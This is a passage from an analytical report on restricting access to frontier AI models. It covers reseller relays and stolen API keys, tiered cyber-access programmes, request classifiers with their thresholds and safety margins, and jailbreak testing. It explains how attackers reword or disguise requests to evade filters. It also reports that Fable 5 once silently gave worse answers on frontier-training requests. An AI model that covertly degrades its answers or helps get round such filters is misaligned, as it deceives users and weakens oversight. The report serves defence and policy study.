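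The relays were on 457 hosting networks. The largest host had about 11% of them, so if it removed all of its relays, roughly nine in ten would still be running.

The researchers then examined the traffic of one cluster in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back.

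This is a ratio of 58 to 1, which Team Cymru considered consistent with large-scale automated querying. But the researchers could not see the prompts or the answers, so they could not tell whether the relays were being used for distillation or some other form of abuse. Ordinary programming work could produce a similar ratio, because an AI coding assistant often sends a long stretch of code and the conversation so far with each request and gets back a few changed lines. Distillation depends on collecting answers, and 1.4 gigabytes would hold about 230,000 answers of a thousand words (6 kilobytes) each. This would be a useful training set, though a small one for a large model.

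The 81 gigabytes are also only about 0.6% of the data users uploaded to the cluster. The rest may have gone to other providers, to cloud platforms that resell the models, or through other intermediaries that also hide the relay.

The cluster had about 13 user addresses per relay (4,000 ÷ 304), which gives a very rough idea of how many people are involved. If that ratio were typical, 10,867 relays would serve about 140,000 addresses, and 80,000 would serve about a million. Either estimate could be badly wrong, because the cluster may have been busier than most, some of the 80,000 relays may be idle, and one address can represent a single person or a whole university.

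Even an exact number of users would not be enough to calculate leakage, the share of harmful attempts that get through. That would require knowing how many people with harmful plans tried to get access, how many gave up at the checks, and how many succeeded through a relay. Team Cymru counted the relays and estimated the traffic through a few of them.

### Whether resellers deliver the advertised model

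A customer who buys access through a relay cannot easily check what is at the other end. Zhang and colleagues investigated this in March 2026 by studying "shadow APIs", their term for services that sell access to commercial models on the reseller's own credentials, get around regional limits and do not document where they send requests.

The researchers began with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of those (23%) used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who did not give a verifiable identity, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

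Shares like this 23% are rarely measured. The figure shows that a regional ban may do little to stop determined and fairly skilled users, though it does not measure harmful use, since these people were writing research papers. Most authors in the larger set of 187 papers worked in places where providers restrict access, such as China.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 combinations in all, to find out what buyers received. They sent each one a set of questions designed to reveal a model's identity and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one on sale, and three more matched the right model but with unusually large differences. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At that rate, 24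 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so errors of the method are unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches, although the trial covered only six setups.

Some buyers paid for a leading model and seem to have received a much weaker one. Answers sold as GPT-5 by two services most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google but about 37% through all three resellers. The identity test still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so the lower scores may have had another cause, such as different settings.

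This could help regional bans slightly, because a person who pays for a dangerous ability may not get it, but the headline result overstates the benefit. Six of the 24 combinations were for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which Chinese users don't need to smuggle. Of the 18 sold as OpenAI or Google models, 15 still matched some model from the same company, so by this measure buyers were getting American models most of the time. In some of the mismatches, the buyer apparently got a larger or newer model than advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

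Zhang and colleagues note that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that it does not show the seller intended to deceive. They also limit their results to the three services tested, at the time of testing. The study did not include Claude, so it does not show what people who buy access to Claude receive.

### Stolen accounts and keys

Some relays run on accounts opened for the purpose, and others run on stolen ones. The theft of paid AI access, which security researchers call LLMjacking, predates the current relays. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described thieves who sold access to people AI companies had banned and to organisations in sanctioned countries. Sysdig calculated that a victim's bill could exceed $100,000 a day.

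Two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported bills of that size from real cases in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), dated 2 November and written with Mandiant, Google's team for responding to break-ins. According to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), which covers the findings, some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they shut the thieves out. In several incidents the victim had never switched on the AI service, and the intruders did so themselves with stolen cloud credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) adds that the victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, in industries from banking to transport.

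These bills show that a stolen account can carry heavy traffic before anyone stops it. One thief made more than 500,000 API calls in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 per second. A provider that looked for sudden jumps in use could catch them quickly in a small account, but a jump may look normal at a large company that has just started to use AI.

Some thieves sell the access to resellers instead of using it themselves. Google calls the resellers' servers "LLM Mixers". They work much like the relays described above, using stolen keys. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

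The most widely repeated figure, a discount of up to 97%, comes instead from a *Financial Times* article of 26 September 2026, for which John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, gave an interview. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* and IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) both retell the article. Google's researchers had found criminal markets offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. The best ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* puts other sellers' typical large discounts at 70% to 90%.

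Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. The user whose request led to the ban then loses perhaps an hour, while the seller has to find another account. A seller who charges $6 a month and replaces the account every week uses more than four accounts a month, and loses money unless each costs less than about $1.40. Faster bans can therefore make the business unprofitable even if they don't stop any particular buyer.

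According to SecurityBrief, an earlier Google publication, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), released on 8 September, reported that average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during the year. This is compatible with a 97% discount, since a price can double from $3 to $6. Google also reported a sharp rise in demand, which would push prices up too, so the increase does not show that the providers' defences are working.

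The same publication describes a supply chain in which different criminals specialize in different steps. Some infostealers now look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that one group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

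Stolen keys are more closely connected to harm than the relays in general. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool being sold on criminal forums, and that the tool runs on stolen keys. The tool's owner can use the model without their own account, and the provider's records lead to the victim of the key theft.

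### The cost of stricter checks

The obvious response is to check more people more thoroughly, but this reduces users' privacy. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot for help with a legal problem or an illness may not want their passport attached to the conversation. The documents and selfies also go to an outside company, so the AI developer depends on that company's security too. If the data is stolen, users can't change their faces the way they would change a password.

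Checks also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. Some holders of Russian passports have reported bans, though these reports do not show how common the problem is. A passport shows nationality, but a regional ban concerns where someone is, and a Russian citizen may have lived in a permitted country for years. Other applicants may have no valid document, or one with a photograph that no longer resembles them.

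The number of wrongly excluded users depends heavily on who applies. Suppose an ID check stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones (invented figures). Among a million applicants of whom 100 are malicious, it stops 90 and refuses about 10,000 honest people, or 111 for each malicious applicant stopped. In a programme that gives access to risky abilities, with 10,000 applicants of whom 100 are malicious, the same check also stops 90 but refuses only 99 honest people. This is a good argument for OpenAI's choice to reserve the strictest checks for users who want more than the ordinary service.

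Location checks raise a similar problem. A time zone is easy to check, but hundreds of millions of people outside China share one with Beijing. Okta reports that Anthropic developed a system that fingerprints accounts to detect abuse in Asian time zones, aimed at proxy services for the Chinese market. Anthropic has said it will remove the system because it now has other methods.

Some people whom a provider excludes turn to resellers instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth of shadow APIs partly to high prices, payment barriers and regional bans, and they decline to treat researchers' use of them as misconduct in itself. Each honest customer who moves to a reseller helps pay for the relay and adds harmless traffic in which a malicious user can hide. These customers are also worse off because some relays harvest their requests. Stricter checks could therefore reduce the number of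 malicious users who come in directly while improving the service for those who use a relay.

### Proposals for closing the gap

Feldman and two co-authors argue that resellers supply China with American models illegally, and that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. American authorities could reach some parts of the market. Team Cymru found a large cluster on rented servers in the United States, and the main relay programs are on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The sellers in Beijing, who take payment through WeChat and Alipay, are much harder to reach. Action against the software would also have to spare its lawful uses, since companies run similar programs to manage their own accounts.

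Team Cymru has given the addresses of the relays it found to the affected AI providers, who can block them or look more closely at the accounts behind them. Investigating the accounts is probably better, because a seller can rent a new server in minutes. A list of addresses will probably soon be out of date, given that the number of known relays has grown from 10,867 to more than 80,000. If an address leads a provider to a pool of accounts, the provider can close them all together, which is a bigger loss for the seller than a blocked address. For this to work well, providers would have to share what they learn, because many relays sell access to several companies' models.

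Companies that buy AI services can reduce the supply of stolen keys, and David advises them to treat an API key like a credit card. David also quotes Hultquist, from The Register's coverage of the Google report, as saying that locking down these resources protects victims from large bills and everyone else from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The victim has a strong reason to avoid a $100,000 bill but bears little of the damage that the buyer of a stolen key does to others. Providers could correct for this by setting a low spending limit on new accounts and raising it only at the customer's request. The limit would cap the use a thief gets from one key, though a seller with many keys could still combine them.

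Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose in their papers which service supplied a model's answers and, where possible, verify it. They are mainly concerned with the reliability of science, but journals that enforced this rule would also make shadow APIs less attractive. Researchers in banned regions would then need a lawful alternative, such as a supervised programme for universities, or they would lose access to the models.

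The hardest case is still the verified person who rents out an account. A provider could ask for a new selfie at intervals, or whenever an account's use changes sharply. This would catch an owner who has sold the account and no longer deals with the buyer, but an owner who still works with the buyer could take the selfie. Every honest customer would also have to take one.

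## Tiered deployment: one model, several levels of permission

In tiered deployment, a developer sells a model with full safeguards to the public and gives vetted users broader permissions. A vetted hospital security team can use the model to stage attacks on the hospital's systems and find weak points, but the public version blocks such requests.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic began in April 2026 with only the restricted tier. As it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most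 of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

The public tier followed on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and offered the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with weaker filters. When Fable's filters classify a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no such switch, so performance in most sessions was the same as with Mythos. The two versions also cost the same.

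The number of organisations with access has not grown steadily. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both models. It then let Mythos return only to "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
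| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, the new ones in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | The same partners |
| Late June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organisations |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | "A set of US organizations" |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Organisations and individuals whose applications Anthropic approves |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants, as before |

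Anthropic has also changed what the public tier permits. Since version 5.1, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model can search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. The remaining filters reduce Fable's performance somewhat. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

Biology has a separate programme. Mythos-class models can predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which helps researchers design gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. In June Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. By September this plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, and the first participants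 had enrolled. The cybersecurity programme removes cyber safeguards but keeps the biology ones, so a login stolen from either programme is of little use for causing harm in the other's field.

### Levels within the restricted tier

In October Anthropic opened the restricted tier to applicants and divided it into three levels. It acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models block most cyber work and that defenders need those abilities too. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

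| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
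| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, since the US government helps review each application |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, but Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most other operators of critical infrastructure. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level.

Applicants for the upper two levels must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic therefore relies partly on an applicant's word for the controls that would prevent a leak. It enforces the user limits more directly. If an organisation on its API platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the restricted access until the number of users is back within the limit.

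Anthropic can also give defenders the model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can steer it towards harmful uses. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit. Security companies can build similar products for their own customers if Anthropic approves each one. Anthropic intends its scans for code that the customer owns. This condition matters because a list of flaws in someone else's software would help an attacker even without an exploit.

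### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI admitted more people sooner. In April, two months after launching Trusted Access for Cyber, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. All get existing models with fewer refusals. Those who pass further checks can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to accept more security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

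By May the programme had a newer model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described three levels of access to it in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Its example uses a published flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts that request. The request doesn't prove that the user owns the website, so at this level OpenAI depends heavily on its vetting of users.

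Anthropic's two versions differ in their filters, whereas OpenAI's Cyber models have also had extra training. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber this training mainly to make it more permissive, and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists a score of 61% for a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. The scores are not directly comparable because each developer used its own tasks.

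The two programmes share some members. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies, five of which were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. An intruder at one of these five might find logins for both developers' restricted models.

### A proposal for tiers set by regulators

In both programmes the developer draws the lines. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to draw them for the whole industry. They propose three tiers:

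- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited models for education. Anyone can use them anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable models for research and business. Users register, and the checks become stricter as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations get access, the provider records their use, and nobody can download the weights.

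A system receives a score from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. Its tier is the highest of the four scores. A tutoring program built on a frontier model would therefore belong in the top tier despite its harmless purpose.

This rule fits the Fable and Mythos split poorly. If a regulator scored the underlying model, both versions would probably fall in the top tier and the public would lose access to Fable. If it scored each version together with its filters, Fable might fall in a lower tier, but the regulator would have to judge how well the filters work. Toh and Jain say that safeguards should survive adversarial testing, but their rules concern access to whole systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict particular uses of one system.

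The mathematical part of the proposal is closer to reactor siting. Toh and Jain define permissible access as the broadest access at which expected risk stays below a limit the regulator chooses. Broader access weakens control, which raises the risk, so a more dangerous system is allowed less access. The dose limits in siting rules work similarly, but siting engineers can use measured leak rates and weather data in their calculations, whereas Toh and Jain describe their curves as illustrative. Regulators would first need to know how much risk each additional user adds.

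### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The case for admitting more users depends on what they achieve. Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another early find was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both flaws.

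By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical in severity. Anthropic also scanned open-source software and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as high or critical, according to a passage from its May update reproduced in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026).

Far fewer have been fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects, and that 97 of them (6%) were confirmed as patched. Those 97 are about 0.4% of everything the open-source scan had found. Some of the gap is because many reports were only weeks old. Anthropic considers checking, reporting and patching flaws the new bottleneck.

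In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. Some of the secrecy is justified, because it gives users time to update before attackers learn of a flaw. Anthropic points to the industry convention of withholding details for 90 days after a discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. But the delay makes new results hard for outsiders to check.

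The security company VulnCheck examined some of the disclosed findings and raised doubts about the totals. It describes a batch that included three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. That batch is too small to establish an error rate for thousands of findings. VulnCheck also notes that Claude assigned the severity ratings, so the reported number of serious flaws depends partly on the model's judgement.

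Publicly available models have also helped fix many flaws. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, then running on the public Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI credits its scanning product, Codex Security, with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Companies that scan their own code can repair it straight away, while a volunteer who receives a stranger's report has to understand and verify it first, so these numbers do not show that the public models are better at finding flaws. They suggest that defenders with limited time for repairs may gain less from a stronger model than from help with patching.

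A partner's list of unpatched vulnerabilities is also a hazard, because anyone who stole it would know where to attack without needing access to Mythos.

### What each new organisation adds to the risk

Each new member can fix more software but also gives outsiders another place to steal or borrow access. Glasswing had only about 50 members in April, when outsiders gained access through a contractor's login.

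The earlier calculation for individual people with access to Mythos also applies to organisations. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak per year among n organisations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the expected number of leaks per year is n ÷ 100.

| Organisations | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|---|
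| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |
| 100,000 | Practically certain | 1,000 |

The 1% figure is invented. A developer can reasonably hope to avoid any leaks in a small programme, but in a large one it has to assume that some access has leaked. The harm then depends on how much an outsider can do with a login and how quickly the developer notices.

This is a problem for Anthropic's longer-term plans, because it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If each member had a 1% chance of a leak per year, a programme with 100,000 members would have about 1,000 leaks a year. A programme of that size would be safe only if most members' access were not very useful to a thief, which is the best argument for Defense Access and for products that return only patches.

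The risk of a leak varies between organisations. A bank with a large security department probably protects its logins better than a two-person software firm, though it may also have more users and attract more skilled attackers. At the one-in-a-thousand risk per person used earlier, an organisation with 25 users has a risk of about 2.5%, and one with 75 users about 7%. One careless organisation with a 30% risk adds as much to the chance of a leak as 35 organisations with a 1% risk each. Rejecting the applicants with the weakest security can therefore reduce the risk more than limiting how many organisations get access.

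The organisations' risks are also not independent, because organisations share cloud platforms, login software and contractors. In an extreme case, all 200 might use the same login supplier, and the only risk might be a 1% yearly chance of a break-in there. The chance of any leak would then be 1% instead of 87%, but a single break-in would expose all 200. The expected number of exposed organisations is two per year in both cases. Attackers also link the risks, because they can try a method that works against one organisation on the others within hours.

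The benefit does not rise in proportion to membership either. Fixing a flaw in a major operating system protects hundreds of millions of people, while a small company that joins later may protect mainly itself. If the risk per member stays the same, at some point the next member adds more risk than protection. Nobody has measured the risk or the protection well enough to say where that point is. It will also move, because a leak matters less once attackers can get similar models elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected that to happen within 6 to 12 months.

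### Who chooses the defenders

Even when a limit is well calculated, someone must decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. It noted that selective access lets developers earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers. It also said that companies with access could build products their competitors cannot match. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes by April, and some of their smaller rivals presumably were not.

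Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the selection is fair. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

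Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the newspaper's list of 15 countries, which includes Britain, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea but none in Africa or Latin America. Hospitals and power companies in countries not on the list often run the same software as those elsewhere, so they benefit when a Glasswing partner fixes it, but this doesn't help with software that only they use.

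Membership narrowed further after the June suspension. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to American organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit international partners as quickly as possible. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). The US government also helps review every application for the top level. This gives a public authority some say in the selection, but a foreign electricity company may not want the US government to help decide how it can test its own network.

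Anthropic's main reply is that it started with organisations whose failure would harm the most people and has since widened access. In May it changed its policy to let partners share their findings with others exposed to similar flaws, as Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. To help groups with little money, it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced a $35 million fund of usage credits in August. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing.

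OpenAI considers it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants to rely instead on objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. It has also committed $10 million in credits to security teams, with smaller organisations in mind. Clear criteria make favouritism harder, and thousands of individuals are a much broader group than 50 large organisations. But OpenAI still writes the criteria, and it limited its most permissive models to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Its objection to central selection therefore applies more strongly to its own scheme as access narrows, and access is narrowest for the models most useful for an attack.

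Toh and Jain would give the choice to regulators, but they concede that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, whoever administers the restrictions. An independent body could publish its reasons, hear appeals and admit applicants who are not profitable customers. It would still have to turn some defenders away, because a tier open to everyone would not restrict anything.

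## Filters that block dangerous requests

Users outside the restricted tiers get a model with request filters. Fable and Mythos run on the same weights, so Anthropic relies heavily on these filters to keep the model's most dangerous hacking abilities from the public. Anthropic also sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, much as a reactor operator keeps people off land where they would probably be safe.

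### From request to answer

The classifier in a request filter is a smaller AI model that the developer trains on examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one. Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from dangerous content, consulted experts, produced new training examples based on the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests.

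In use, a typical filter works in four steps:

1. The user sends a request, and the classifier reads it.
2. The classifier gives it a score, for example from 0 (surely harmless) to 1 (surely dangerous).
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the main model answers. If not, the system refuses or passes the request to a weaker model.

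The classifier also checks the model's answers, since an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous one.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that after a flagged cyber request in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the session stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. The same rule applies to Opus 5.5. Biology requests have gone to Opus 5 since the summer. Using a weaker model helps honest users more than a refusal would, while limiting malicious users to what that model can do.

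Fable 5 at first handled requests for help with training frontier language models differently, giving users worse answers without telling them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that this made any Anthropic release hard to trust, and the company quickly replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The visible switch is fairer to honest users, but attackers can also see that the filter caught their request, then reword it and try again.

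### Choosing the threshold

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it misses a dangerous one. Lowering the threshold for blocking causes more false positives and fewer false negatives.

Suppose a filter receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones (all the figures in this example are invented).

| Threshold | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
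|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more dangerous requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 45 for each dangerous request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only eight more dangerous requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or 500 for each dangerous one stopped. At the lowest threshold, the filter blocks only 5% of harmless requests, but 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless because dangerous requests are so rare.

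Anthropic has published figures of this kind for a related tool. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 checks each conversation for signs of misuse after it has answered. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages exclude any harmful conversations that the stronger classifier also missed.

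Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the developer has to train a classifier that separates harmless from dangerous requests more accurately.

### The safety margin and the exclusion area

Many cybersecurity requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous. Anthropic sorts them into four categories, and published this list of what it intended Fable 5's filters to do with each in summer 2026:

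| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
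| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing how malware works | Allow |

The filter deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. Much of this margin consists of requests in the low-risk category, but it also includes some benign ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

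The margin is meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks, which Anthropic divides into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in the margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones beyond it, but none of the clearly harmful ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific dangerous answer and little else. A universal jailbreak gets the model to engage in a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

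A filter's safety margin resembles a reactor's exclusion area. If a containment leaks somewhat more than expected, the highest doses still fall on land without residents. If a user misleads a filter slightly, the requests that slip through are still probably harmless. An exclusion area takes up useful land and a filter's margin blocks legitimate work, and both should grow with the hazard. In the weather that the 1962 siting guide assumes, doubling a reactor's power pushes the exclusion boundary about 59% farther out, because the dose is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power of 1.5. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities, but it had no comparable formula for setting the width.

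The comparison with exclusion zones fails because the two buffers measure different things. An exclusion zone is a physical distance, which stays the same however someone describes it, while a filter relies on a classifier's estimate of how close a request is to danger. An attacker can change that estimate by rewording the request. If the reworded request gets the same answer, it is as dangerous as the original but harder for the classifier to recognise.

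A radioactive cloud must cross the exclusion area to reach a town, and it thins out on the way, but a jailbreak can avoid a classifier's safety margin altogether. If an attacker disguises a request to build ransomware as a routine debugging question, the classifier may score it well below the margin and allow it. A wider margin helps with requests that the classifier scores slightly too low, but much less with those it scores far too low.

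Even an accurate classifier has trouble with requests for information that can be used for both good and bad purposes. Anthropic's biology announcement gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. It warns that skilled attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous work look like ordinary research. The wording of such a request may be honest, and the filter cannot observe the user's intention, which would reveal the danger.

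The boundary also depends on what other companies sell, whereas a reactor's exclusion zone doesn't have to change because someone builds another reactor elsewhere. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but let it find those they can already detect. When a competitor releases a stronger model, some requests therefore become less risky to answer.

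### What jailbreak testers have found

Anthropic first tested Fable 5's filters without trying to evade them. It gave the model a set of hacking tasks while the filters blocked flagged answers outright, and it reports that Fable made no progress on them. Like a leak test of a reactor containment, this measures how well the barrier works when no one is trying to get past it.

In one test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits or avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none, and the partner found its safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This is good evidence that the safeguards block casual misuse, but serious attackers can invent new techniques and spread their requests over a long conversation.

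In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could rewind or restart whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system it offers customers.

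The best-known result comes from an external bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, which puts a rough limit on how easy one was to find. If discoveries come at random at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. That is about two months of work for one full-time tester, or less than a week for a team of ten. The true rate could be far lower, but the bounty alone does not show that it is.

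Testers also differ in skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. It had not completed one when Anthropic released Fable 5, and other outside teams had found none on long tasks. By 30 June, testers still had not found one. But a skilled team's partial success in a short time is a reason not to give too much weight to the 1,000 hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

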